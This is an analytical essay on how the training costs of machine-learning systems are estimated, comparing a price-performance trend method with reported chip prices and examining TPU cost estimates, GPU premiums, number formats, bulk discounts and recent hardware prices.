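The costs of the 48 systems grew by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year (90% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.52), or about 2.8-fold. The fitted cost of an average system rose from $0.10 in June 2009 to $80,000 in July 2022. The trend method gives the same cost for 2022 but only $0.02 for 2009, so its growth rate is slightly faster, at 0.51 orders of magnitude a year.

For individual systems, the chip-price estimates are about twice as high on average, mainly because data-centre GPUs cost more for their speed than the average GPU. The difference is smaller for some of the most expensive systems. Three of them set cost records:

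| System | Published | Chip-price method | Trend method | Distance above the chip-price trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | September 2016 | $300,000 | – | 3.1 orders of magnitude |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $1.1 million | $700,000 | 2.1 orders of magnitude |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Late 2021 | $3.0 million | $2.1 million | 1.9 orders of magnitude |

GNMT, Google's translation system, stands out in this sample as AlphaGo Zero does in the full data set. It cost more than a thousand times as much as the fitted average for its date, and more than three and a half years passed before another system in the sample exceeded it. Megatron-Turing NLG is the most expensive of the 48 systems, but only because the sample lacks PaLM and its successor Minerva, which each cost about 50% more by the trend method.

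Only six of the 48 systems count as large-scale. Their costs grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.4, the same as the trend method gave for its 25 large-scale systems. But six systems are too few to confirm that result. Extending their trend to 2030 gives a cost between $2 million and $9 billion, and Cottier advised readers to disregard that forecast.

The study's summary table also gives a fitted cost for these six systems that rises from $200 in September 2016 to $70,000 in May 2022. These figures look like a mistake, and appear to come from the line fitted to all 48 systems. They imply growth of about 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, not 0.2, and GNMT cost $300,000 in September 2016.

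### How stable the growth rate is

To see how much the growth rate depends on the years chosen, Cottier split the data at September 2015, when the first large-scale systems appeared, and fitted a separate line to each part.

| Period | Trend method | Chip-price method |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2022 | 0.51 (124 systems) | 0.44 (48 systems) |
| 2009–August 2015 | 0.55 (23 systems) | 0.84 (9 systems) |
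| September 2015–2022 | 0.44 (101 systems) | 0.35 (39 systems) |

By the chip-price method, costs grew almost sevenfold a year before September 2015 and 2.2-fold a year afterwards. The 90% intervals, 0.61 to 1.14 and 0.14 to 0.55 orders of magnitude per year, do not overlap. Taken at face value, this would mean spending growth slowed sharply in 2015.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The early rate comes from nine systems spread over six years, so one unusually cheap or expensive system near either end can change the slope of the line. The trend method also shows slower growth after 2015, but the change is much smaller and its intervals overlap widely. Cottier gave the early chip-price figure little weight and expected more data to make the chip-price method about as stable as the trend method.

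Because of this instability, Cottier preferred the trend method for estimating growth, even though he trusted the chip-price method more for individual systems. His overall growth rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year is a weighted mixture of both methods' results, and is closer to the trend method's 0.51.

The preference for the trend method was specific to this data set. Cottier thought it could well change if someone found chip prices for a comparable number of systems, and recommended starting with TPUs.

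### Putting a price on TPUs

Cottier and colleagues filled this gap in 2024 by estimating what a TPU cost Google. They made a low and a high estimate for each version of the chip, then combined the two.

The low figure is a manufacturing cost. It is based on the cost of making an H100 and its share of the server, an estimated $8,665, adjusted for the TPU's speed and release date. A TPU v4, for instance, has 28% of the H100's speed and came out over a year earlier, when the same speed cost about 1.48 times as much according to the price-performance trend. Multiplying $8,665 by 0.28 and 1.48 gives about $3,600. Removing the server's share leaves roughly $2,200 for the chip itself. This is probably too low, because it leaves out the cost of designing the chip and the chip company Broadcom's help. Google also makes fewer TPUs than NVIDIA makes GPUs, so each one is likely to cost more.

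The high figure is the price Google could have charged if it had sold the chip. Cottier and colleagues compared each TPU with NVIDIA GPUs of similar speed and age, again adjusting for the release date. They estimated about $12,100 for the TPU v4. This is probably more than the chip cost Google, because a GPU's price includes NVIDIA's mark-up.

They combined the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This mean is above the low estimate and below the high one by the same factor, which suits estimates that differ by a factor of four or five.

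| Chip | Manufacturing cost | Price of an equivalent GPU | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 (2015) | $2,650 | $11,263 | $5,463 |
| TPU v2 (2017) | $2,619 | $9,752 | $5,054 |
| TPU v3 (2018) | $2,591 | $10,742 | $5,276 |
| TPU v4 (2021) | $2,203 | $12,119 | $5,176 |

All four versions come out at about $5,000. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since the manufacturing costs all derive from the same H100 figure. The TPU v1 estimate extrapolates that figure back seven years using the average price-performance trend, which is the kind of assumption the chip-price method was meant to avoid. Cottier and colleagues considered their TPU unit costs accurate to within a factor of four, compared with a factor of two for GPUs.

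By these estimates, TPUs were good value for Google. The TPU v3 has a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP/s, so at $5,276 it offers 2.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, nearly twice as much as a V100 at its reported price. In the measurements that Patterson and colleagues collected, four large Google models also reached 28% to 39% of the TPU v3's peak, while GPT-3 reached about 20% of the V100's. But the comparison is uneven because it compares an estimate of Google's own cost with a price that includes NVIDIA's profit.

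Including TPUs also affects the growth rate. Costs grew 2.4-fold a year across the 41 frontier models in the 2024 study, and about threefold a year across the 22 models that didn't rely on estimated TPU costs. The faster rate is based on more reliable prices, but it excludes almost half of the models, including some of Google's largest.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its current data on chip sales takes a narrower approach to TPUs, estimating the average price that Google pays per chip from a model of production costs, supported by Broadcom's statements to investors and by press reports. TPU estimates now matter for developers other than Google. Anthropic committed in October 2025 to using up to one million TPUs through Google's cloud service, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). If Google rents the chips out at a profit, its cost per chip would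 give only a lower limit on what Anthropic pays to train a model on them.

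## Why do the two methods disagree on cost but hardly on growth?

The chip-price method gives costs about twice as high as the trend method, but a slightly lower growth rate of 0.44 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.51. The trend method's growth rate is based on all 124 systems, while the chip-price method's is based on only the 48 whose developers used NVIDIA GPUs. The differences between the published results may therefore come from the sample as well as the chip prices.

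### Both methods on the same 48 systems

To separate the two, Cottier ran the trend method again on just those 48 systems. Both methods then used the same compute, publication dates, utilisation and replacement time, and differed only in the price-performance term.

Leaving out 76 systems lowered the trend method's growth rate to 0.44, the same as the chip-price method's. Replacing the average price trend with reported chip prices therefore made no visible difference to the growth rate.

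The two fitted lines were parallel, but the chip-price line was higher and reached any given cost about seven months earlier. At 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, costs grow by 7/12 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26 orders of magnitude in seven months. The chip-price method therefore gave a cost for the average system about 1.8 times as high, which Cottier rounds to two.

| Systems and method | Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Fitted cost, June 2009 | Fitted cost, July 2022 |
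|---|---|---|---|
| 124 systems, trend method | 0.51 | $0.02 | $80,000 |
| 48 systems, trend method | 0.44 | about $0.06 | about $44,000 |
| 48 systems, chip-price method | 0.44 | $0.10 | $80,000 |

Cottier gives no dollar figures for the middle row. They come from dividing the last row by 1.8.

Both published lines end at $80,000 in 2022 because two differences cancel. The longer list has a higher fitted cost that year, probably because it includes Google's large TPU systems, and the chip-price method raises the cost of the systems on the shorter list by about the same factor. Without the middle row, the table would make it look as if the methods disagreed in 2009 and came to agree by 2022.

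Even the effect of the sample is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the two published growth rates overlap, so part of the difference between the rates may be due to chance in which systems Cottier could trace to a GPU.

The test also helps to explain why the chip-price method shows much faster growth before September 2015. The tiny sample is a more likely cause than chip prices. Cottier did not report a same-sample test for that period, but if chip prices had caused the difference, the ratio between the two methods' estimates would have had to grow more than fiftyfold in about six years. The price-performance of NVIDIA's cards never differed that much from the trend.

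In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found much the same pattern among frontier models. Changing the rate at which chips lose value changed the costs but did not significantly change their growth. Lowering that rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year reduced costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. Even an extreme rate of 0.3 raised costs by only 30%. Using cloud rental prices instead of purchase prices roughly doubled the costs, but growth rose only from 2.4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, which was not a statistically significant difference.

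Changing the list of models could matter more. Most ways of defining a frontier model gave similar growth, but one, which picked the models furthest above the compute trend, left out many early models and gave slower growth. Without the TPU-trained models, growth rose to about threefold a year, a statistically significant increase. That comparison is harder to interpret than the 2023 test, though, because it removed both a group of models and the least reliable prices.

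### Why the slope stays the same

The parallel lines follow from the way a trend line is fitted. For a system published at time tᵢ, let yᵢ be the logarithm of its cost by the trend method. By the chip-price method, the logarithm is yᵢ + dᵢ, where

dᵢ = log₁₀(price-performance on the trend line / price-performance of the chip used)

A chip that offers half as much speed per dollar as the trend line differs from it by a factor of two, and dᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of that factor, about 0.3.

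Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a straight line, gives the slope as

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average publication date. Putting yᵢ + dᵢ in place of yᵢ splits the sum into two parts:

slope of chip-price costs = slope of trend-method costs + Σ(tᵢ − t̄)dᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

If the gap is the same for every system, d can be taken outside the sum, leaving d × Σ(tᵢ − t̄). The differences between the dates and their average add up to zero, so this term is zero and the slope does not change. The line moves up by d, because a fitted line always passes through the average of its points, and adding d to every point raises that average by d. The horizontal distance between the lines is d divided by the slope, so a factor of 1.8 corresponds to seven months.

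The gap doesn't have to be constant, though, and in Cottier's data it is not. It is about 1.6 for GPT-3 and 1.4 for Megatron-Turing NLG. The extra term is simply the slope of a line fitted to the gaps, so the growth rates agree whenever the gaps have no trend over time. Suppose a developer publishes one system a year, and its costs by the trend method triple each time:

| Year | Trend method | Gap, first case | Chip-price cost, first case | Gap, second case | Chip-price cost, second case |
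|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 3 | $3,000 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $3,000 | 1 | $3,000 | 2 | $6,000 |
| 3 | $9,000 | 3 | $27,000 | 4 | $36,000 |

In both cases, one method gives costs about twice as high as the other on average. In the first, the ratio between them varies without a trend, so the fitted growth is still threefold a year. In the second, the ratio doubles every year, so the fitted growth is sixfold a year. The average ratio therefore doesn't tell us whether the growth rates will agree.

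For the 48 systems, the two methods' growth rates agreed to the two decimal places that Cottier published. The gaps between their cost estimates therefore had a slope of less than 0.01 orders of magnitude a year, so the fitted gap changed by no more than about a third over the 13 years. Cottier attributes this to the delay between a GPU's release and its use in training, which stayed roughly constant on average. A constant delay puts every chip behind the trend by the same factor.

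This may not be the whole explanation. Newer data-centre GPUs were closer to the trend than older ones, which should have narrowed the gap between the two cost estimates over time. A move from gaming cards to data-centre GPUs would have widened it, and the two changes could have cancelled out. If so, the growth rates are equal partly by chance.

### Why data-centre GPUs fall below the trend

Cottier plotted each GPU's price-performance against the publication date of the system it had trained. NVIDIA's GeForce GTX gaming cards kept pace with the trend line, judging by eye, but data-centre GPUs offered about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the line on average.

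A mixture of the two groups can produce the overall gap. If the two methods agree on cost for gaming cards and differ by a factor of 2.5 for data-centre GPUs, the geometric mean of the gap is about 1.8 when two thirds of the systems use data-centre GPUs.

Cottier thought that NVIDIA's large premium for data-centre GPUs was the likely cause. A large premium is possible, since Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 costs about $5,300 to make, excluding its share of the server, and Epoch AI puts its 2023 price at $30,000. However, the manufacturing figure excludes design costs, and a wide margin on data-centre GPUs explains the gap between the two methods only if the margin on gaming cards is narrower.

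Some of the extra money also buys better parts. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that NVIDIA began fitting its data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory in 2016, which is faster and more expensive than the graphics memory in its gaming cards. The first generation to use it could move up to 732 gigabytes a second, more than twice the previous generation's maximum. Training often has to wait for data from memory, so faster memory is worth paying for, but a measure based on FLOP/s does not account for it.

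Cottier also suggested that NVIDIA might set a high opening price because it expects large customers to bargain. Buyers of gaming cards don't negotiate, so only the data-centre prices would be inflated. If so, the gap between the prices customers actually pay is smaller than the gap between reported prices. A 50% discount, for example, would reduce a 2.5-fold gap to 1.25-fold. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders can't tell from reported prices whether large customers got a discount.

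Fast links between chips could be another reason to pay more. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so developers spread the work over many, which must constantly exchange results. Sid Black, who led the development of the language model GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the connections between chips are the bottleneck in training large language models. Epoch AI notes that an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second over NVIDIA's own links, seven times as much as over PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer. Gaming cards have much slower links than the chips in specialised clusters, and some chips with good price-performance may not be usable in a large cluster.

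This is a good reason for laboratories to buy data-centre GPUs, but it does less to explain their price. At the reported prices, the V100's SXM2 version, which has faster links, cost 27% more than the PCIe version and was 12% faster, so its buyers paid about 14% more for each FLOP/s. Some of that premium may have been for memory, because the SXM2 price is for a 32-gigabyte version. A 14% premium cannot account for a 2.5-fold gap, and the PCIe version was already expensive without the faster links.

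The links do affect how to interpret the gap. Both methods assume 35% utilisation for every system. If gaming cards spend more time waiting for each other, their real utilisation in a large cluster is lower. A gaming card with 2.5 times the speed per dollar would lose that advantage if its utilisation fell to 14% while the data-centre GPU stayed at 35%. The trend method would then underestimate the cost of large systems even if their developers had used gaming cards.

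### How much of the gap comes from delay

The gap of 2.5 compares a chip with the trend line on the day the developer published the system, not the day the chip came out. It therefore includes any progress in the average GPU between those dates.

Cottier assumed an average delay of two years, mainly because developers were still publishing systems trained on V100s about four years after the chip's release. The trend line rises by about 76% in two years. Dividing the data-centre gap of 2.5 by 1.76 leaves a gap of 1.4 on the release date. On these figures, the delay accounts for more than half of the data-centre gap on a logarithmic scale.

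Data-centre GPUs may still carry a premium over gaming cards as large as a factor of 2.5. Developers also use gaming cards for some time after release, yet systems trained on them stayed close to the trend line, so the cards must have started above it. If the delay is similar for both kinds of chip, it cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when a data-centre GPU is compared with the average for a later date.

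GPT-3 is the clearest case. When NVIDIA released the V100 in 2017, it offered about a quarter more performance per dollar than the trend line. By May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, the line had doubled and was 1.6 times as high as the V100. The trend method's estimate for GPT-3 is lower than the chip-price method's entirely because of this delay. With the line's 2017 value, the trend method would give $1.4 million, which is higher than the chip-price method's $1.1 million.

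The chip-price method keeps the price from around the release date, so whether the delay made the training run more expensive depends on what OpenAI or Microsoft paid. The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues reduced the value of a chip by 28% for each year between its purchase and the start of training, so a longer delay lowers the estimated cost. When they varied the dates to give the chips more time to lose value, costs fell by 4% on average, and allowing less time raised them by 10%. Neither change affected the growth rate.

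### A mismatch of number formats

The V100's good position in 2017 seems to conflict with a large premium because the trend line uses 32-bit speed, while the chip-price method uses each chip's fastest speed. The V100 is fastest in its tensor mode, in which special circuits called tensor cores multiply whole blocks of 16-bit numbers at once.

Epoch AI found that a chip is, on average, about eight times as fast with 16-bit numbers in tensor mode as with 32-bit numbers in the ordinary mode. The average GPU takes more than seven years to improve that much on the 2022 trend line.

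Using the trend line's own measure shows how much the tensor mode hides. At its 32-bit speed, the V100 offers 1.55 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, about 13 times less than the trend line in May 2020. That is why the 32-bit speed would put GPT-3 at about $9 million, against $700,000 by the trend method. Cottier did not publish this comparison, but the parts fit together as follows:

- In 2017, the V100 offered about 6.5 times less 32-bit speed per dollar than the trend line.
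- The line doubled before OpenAI published GPT-3, which makes the gap 13.
- The tensor mode makes the V100 eight times as fast, which brings the gap back to 1.6.

The $9 million figure is not a realistic cost for GPT-3. OpenAI measured a training speed well above the V100's 32-bit peak, so the chips must have been running in a faster mode. The calculation shows only that the two estimates differ modestly because much larger effects nearly cancel.

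The same cancellation appears across several GPU generations. The table below compares each GPU with the trend line on its release date, using release prices collected by Cottier and colleagues and speeds from Epoch AI's hardware data. The line's earlier values are extrapolated back from 2 × 10¹⁰ in May 2020, with a doubling time of 2.46 years. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| GPU and release date | Reported price | 32-bit speed | Fastest speed | Gap with 32-bit speed | Gap with fastest speed |
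|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80, November 2014 | $5,000 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| P100 PCIe, June 2016 | $5,699 | 9.5 | 19 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| V100 SXM2, March 2018 | $11,458 | 16 | 125 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| A100 SXM4, May 2020 | $15,000 | 19 | 312 | 16 | 1.0 |

These data-centre GPUs did not improve in 32-bit speed per dollar. The K80 offered 1.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar and the A100 about 1.3 billion, while the average GPU improved nearly fivefold. The gap closed when each chip was measured at its fastest speed. This fits Cottier's observation that the V100 and A100 started much closer to the trend than earlier data-centre GPUs did, and suggests that the reason was their tensor mode rather than a smaller price premium.

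This comparison uses only four chips, and their prices are rough. At the $10,000 that some server makers first charged for an A100, the chip would have been about 1.6 times better than the trend line instead of level with it. Converting the older prices to 2020 dollars would slightly widen the gaps for the K80 and P100. Neither change would remove the growing gap in 32-bit speed.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used 32-bit speeds because they were available for all 470 GPUs, while only 91 had both a price and a 16-bit speed. Epoch AI reports that 16-bit price-performance doubled every 2.3 years among those 91. That is not significantly different from the 32-bit rate, although the interval of 1.69 to 3.62 years is wide enough to allow a real difference. The similar rates justify using 32-bit data to measure growth, but they don't make the 32-bit level of price-performance correct for a developer who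 trains in tensor mode.

Del Sozzo and colleagues think that treating ordinary and tensor speeds as separate series makes even the estimated growth rate less accurate. Ordinary and tensor circuits share the space on a chip, so a manufacturer can give up one kind of speed to gain the other. They therefore used whichever speed was higher for each GPU. This helps explain why they found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, while Epoch AI, which kept the two series separate, found 30%. The different selection of chips also contributes to the gap.

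The gap for GPT-3 under a consistent comparison is uncertain, but it would be somewhere between a factor of 1.6 and a factor of 13. A trend line based on each GPU's fastest speed would be higher in 2020 than the one Cottier used, because some gaming cards have a tensor mode. In Epoch AI's data, the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti from 2018 reaches 13 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 110 trillion in tensor mode. But the whole line would not rise by a factor of eight, because many of the GPUs behind it have no tensor mode.

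The chip-price method can also go wrong because it assumes that every developer used the fastest mode available. Cottier chose this assumption because it reflects the best performance a developer could have achieved, but some developers still trained with 32-bit numbers on chips that had a tensor mode. If one of them reached 35% of a V100's 32-bit peak, the real cost per FLOP was eight times the estimate.

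### The same comparison for late 2025

More recent data avoid much of this mismatch. In its sales-weighted series for chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI multiplies peak speed by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip that performs twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. The series also covers chips from Google and Amazon and includes no gaming cards.

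In the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The last column of the table shows what a training run would cost on each chip if an estimate based on that average came to $10 million. It assumes the same utilisation and replacement time throughout.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending | Cost of the run |
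|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% | $23 million |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.76 | 26% | $13 million |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 | 53% | $10 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% | $5.3 million |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% | $4.0 million |
| All others | 2.42 | 15% | $9.6 million |

In Cottier's data, the average price trend usually gave the lower estimate. Here, whether it gives a lower or higher estimate depends on the chip. The average understates the cost of a run on H100s by a factor of 2.3 and overstates the cost of a run on TPU v6e chips by a factor of 2.5. It is almost exactly right for the GB300, because more than half of the spending was on that chip.

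Delay causes most of the difference for the H100, as it did for the V100. Only 1% of the spending in late 2025 went to H100s and H200s, so a developer who published a system trained on H100s then had probably bought or rented older ones. In the last quarter of 2023, H100s made up most of the spending and were only about 9% worse than the average purchase. An H100 at its 2023 price was 2.8 times worse than the average for late 2025. Using the average from the purchase date would have removed nearly all of the error.

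The H20, a weaker NVIDIA chip made mainly for export under American restrictions, offers little performance for its price even when new. In the third quarter of 2025, it offered about a third of an H100's performance per dollar, while the average purchase offered 2.3 times as much as an H100. Using the average would therefore understate the cost of a run on new H20s about sevenfold.

The TPU's advantage depends partly on how Epoch AI defines price. It counts what customers pay for NVIDIA's chips, but only what TPUs and Trainium2 cost Google and Amazon. If an outside developer paid 2.5 times Google's cost, the TPU would be no better than the average. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, but the data does not yet include those sales.

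Number formats still distort the scores somewhat. Epoch AI credits the GB300 with roughly 200 times the performance of a P100, but the 16-bit speeds in Epoch AI's own hardware data give a ratio of only about 130. The higher figure fits the chip's 4-bit mode, which is unusually fast even after adjusting for the number of bits. At 16 bits, the GB300's GPUs are no faster than the GB200's. Unless a GB300 costs less than a GB200, it cannot offer more 16-bit performance per dollar, so its score for a 16-bit run should be at most 1.76. The average would then fall from 2.3 to about 2.0. A run on H100s would cost about twice the average estimate, and a run on TPU v6e chips about a third of it.

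The growth rates may no longer agree either. In early 2023, the average purchase gave about 15% more computation per dollar than an H100, and by the end of 2025 it gave 2.3 times as much as an H100. If a developer trained on H100s throughout, its costs would grow about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year faster by the chip-price method than by the trend method. If it moved from H100s to GB300s, the two rates would be almost the same. If it moved from H100s to its own TPU v6e chips, which only Google could do at these prices, its costs would grow about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year more slowly by the chip-price method.

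## What did large buyers really pay for their chips?

The trend method and the chip-price method both use reported prices, but the developers of the largest systems probably paid different prices. A company that orders thousands of GPUs at once can negotiate a discount, but it may have to pay more than the reported price if it orders during a shortage. Either method could therefore overestimate or underestimate the true cost of the company's hardware.

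### Why outsiders don't know the price

In 2022, The Next Platform called NVIDIA's lack of list prices a bad practice because it leaves buyers with no reference point for judging how much a seller adds when chips are scarce or how much a reseller takes off when they are plentiful. Without a list price, nobody outside the deal can tell whether $15,000 for an A100 is a mark-up or a discount.

Confidentiality agreements probably keep large customers' negotiated prices secret, and Cottier thought that some customers might also get unannounced bulk discounts without negotiating. Published prices may include other charges. For example, a Japanese reseller listed the H100 before its release for $36,405, including about $3,300 in sales tax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H100 80GB Price Revealed*.

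NVIDIA could afford large discounts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* compares a street price of $25,000 to $30,000 for the cheapest H100 with an estimated production cost of $3,320. At half the street price, the chip would still sell for about four times that estimate. But a seller that can't make enough chips has little reason to cut its prices. According to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), NVIDIA's supply still falls short of demand, and the company keeps 75% of its revenue after production costs. That margin is based on what customers actually paid, so NVIDIA is very profitable even after any discounts.

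### How the price of one chip changes

The shortage raised the price of the 40-gigabyte A100 from $10,000 to $15,000 and that of the 80-gigabyte version from about $12,000 to $17,500. By 2022, according to Cottier and colleagues, the 40-gigabyte version had come down to $12,500. That is 17% less than during the shortage but 25% more than at the start, so whether the price rose or fell depends on which earlier price an estimator uses.

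Trade restrictions can have a similar effect. The H800 was a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China under American export rules. Epoch AI found a report of H800 street prices between $35,000 and $69,000, but considers the upper end unrepresentative and assumes $25,000 to $35,000 in its own model.

Once supply improves, prices usually fall, but slowly:

| Chip | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
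|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | $5,000 (2014) | $3,700 (2016) | −26% |
| A100, 40 GB | $15,000 (2020) | $12,500 (2022) | −17% |
| H100 and H200 | $30,000 (2023) | $26,000 (2025) | −13% |

The first two rows come from Cottier and colleagues, and the last from the prices Epoch AI uses to model chip sales. All three price drops are much smaller than the 43% drop that the average trend implies over two years.

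The H100 figures are modelled prices with wide ranges, from $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023 and from $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. They also combine the H100 with the H200, a 2024 upgrade that has more memory and costs more to make, so the price of the H100 alone may have fallen further. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that NVIDIA was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 by September 2024, after a recent price cut.

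Anyone estimating prices from public listings would miss this decline. Epoch AI collected a small number of these listings and found that complete H100 servers generally cost about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time.

### Cottier's discount correction

Cottier expected the largest buyers to pay less than the reported price and guessed that they paid half. The discount would not apply to everyone, since a university laboratory that buys a few GPUs has little bargaining power. Cottier therefore applied it only to the 77% of systems whose development involved industry. The average cost, as a share of the original estimate, becomes

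0.77 × 0.5 + 0.23 × 1 = 0.615

This is a reduction of about 39%. Cottier used it to work out an overall best guess but left the published results of the chip-price method unchanged.

Cottier said the 50% figure was an intuition, and no data on negotiated prices support it. The 77% figure comes from counting systems with a company behind them. This is a rough stand-in for buyers who could bargain, because a start-up with eight GPUs gets the same discount as Microsoft.

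The 39% is also an average that fits no individual system, because under Cottier's assumptions a system's cost either falls by half or stays the same. GPT-3 is clearly an industrial system, so its estimate would fall from $1.1 million to $550,000. The estimated total cost of all the systems would probably fall by closer to 50%, because companies paid for most of the expensive ones.

The correction would barely affect the growth rate of costs. If no developer got the discount in 2009, every developer got it in 2022, and the share rose steadily in between, the growth rate would be 0.02 orders of magnitude a year lower than the chip-price method's 0.44.

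### Why agreement would prove little

On the same 48 systems, the chip-price method gives costs about 1.8 times as high as the trend method. Multiplying 1.8 by 0.615 leaves a ratio of 1.1, so Cottier's correction would remove nearly all of the difference. Other discounts would remove less:

| Discount for industrial buyers | Average ratio to the trend method | Chip-price estimate for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
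| None | 1.8 | $1.1 million |
| 20% | 1.5 | $880,000 |
| 30% | 1.4 | $770,000 |
| 50% | 1.1 | $550,000 |

The trend method contains no information about discounts, so the last row is not evidence that the method was right. Its estimates are lower because it ignores the premium on data-centre chips and the delay before publication. A 50% discount would happen to offset both, but a laboratory that paid full price would have no such offset. For GPT-3, the discount more than offsets them, bringing the estimate below the trend method's $700,000.

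The comparison in the table is also slightly unfair to the chip-price method, because the average price trend includes data-centre GPUs at their reported prices. Discounting those as well would raise the trend line and lower the trend method's estimates, so some of the gap between the two methods would return.

### Evidence from the H100 and its successors

Better evidence on discounts has appeared since 2023. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that NVIDIA had sold 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, outside China for $100 billion, or an average of $25,000 each. This average is based on revenue, so it includes any discounts NVIDIA gave, and large customers weigh heavily in it because they bought the most.

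Both of Huang's figures are round, however. Epoch AI used NVIDIA's accounts to estimate Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which suggests an average price nearer $30,000. Epoch AI's hardware database lists a 2022 price of $34,000 for the H100. The average customer therefore paid roughly 12% to 26% less than the listed price, though part of that difference is the ordinary fall in price after release.

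Prices for complete servers allow a more direct comparison between large and small buyers. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the largest cloud companies paid $190,000 for a server with eight H100s, or about $23,750 per GPU. That is 32% less than the $35,000 in public listings. For the GB200, a later chip that NVIDIA mostly sells in racks of 72, the firm estimates a price of $3.2 million a rack for the largest cloud companies and $3.5 million for smaller ones, a difference of only 9%.

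These are analysts' estimates, and they differ by more than the discount they are used to measure. The bank HSBC put the same GB200 rack at $2.6 million. Still, the recent figures suggest discounts of perhaps 10% to 30%, well below Cottier's guess of 50%. That guess could still be right for the period it covered, since NVIDIA may have had more reason to please a large customer before the rush for AI chips began in 2023.

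Epoch AI warns that actual prices vary by customer, volume and timing, and uses one representative price per chip only because it lacks better data. Its modelled price of $26,000 for the H100 in 2025 is therefore a reasonable input when nothing else is known about the developer, but it doesn't show what Microsoft or Meta paid.

### Prices in company announcements

Some buyers disclose what they spent, usually because they have shareholders to inform. IREN, a Bitcoin miner that now also rents out AI chips, has announced several orders. The Energy Mag's *IREN Doubles GPU Fleet With $193M Blackwell Purchase to Accelerate AI Pivot* (2025) reports that it bought 4,200 B200 GPUs in August 2025 for about $193 million, or $46,000 each. A few days later, TechIntelPro's *IREN Expands AI Cloud with NVIDIA GB300 and B300 GPUs* (2025) reported an order for 2,400 newer GPUs at about $168 million, or $70,000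 each. Capital Brief's *IREN buys 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, to raise $8.5b in equity* puts a later order for more than 50,000 B300s at $3.5 billion, or just under $70,000 each.

The $70,000 figure should not be used as the price of a chip, because the B200 order also included "ancillary equipment". Another IREN order covered GPUs, servers, storage, networking, integration services and warranties, according to The Star's *IREN to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion* (2026). IREN would pay for all of it only after delivery, and that delay also has value to the buyer.

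Although the disclosed total is reliable, a chip price estimated by removing the extras is unreliable because it depends on how much they are assumed to cost. For older NVIDIA systems, Cottier and colleagues found that a server cost about 1.64 times as much as its GPUs, and that networking between servers added another 23% to the total. At those ratios, a $70,000 bundle contains a chip worth about $35,000. In one estimate for an H100 server, the extras cost only 38% as much as the GPUs, which would make the chip worth about $51,000.

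Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU. HSBC's estimate was lower, at $3 million per rack. Apple may have paid more because it buys fewer AI chips than the large cloud companies, or the two figures may cover different equipment.

In some deals, part of the discount doesn't appear in the price. AMD (2025), NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, disclosed in a securities filing that it had given OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it or its partners buy AMD's chips, with the first batch due after one gigawatt of chips is delivered. According to OpenAI, the later stages run up to six gigawatts and also depend on AMD's share price and on milestones that OpenAI has to reach.

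Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* reports a share-price target of $600, at which the full set of shares would be worth $96 billion. For OpenAI, the shares work like a rebate on the chips, but the size of the rebate depends on the share price. Until OpenAI received the shares, even someone who had seen the invoice could not say what a training run on these chips had cost.

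### The memory shortage of 2026

Prices of AI hardware have recently been rising again, this time because of memory. In August 2026, Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that some of NVIDIA's largest customers would in many cases pay over 15% more for servers with its chips. The increase depends on how much memory a system contains and applies to systems shipped from early 2027, including those with the current Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle had already told their customers about the increase.

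Even a signed contract may not fix the price. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that server makers raised prices by as much as 45% months after customers had signed. Some financial firms paid anyway because they thought the computing power was worth it. An outsider who relied on the price in one of those contracts would have greatly underestimated what the buyer paid.

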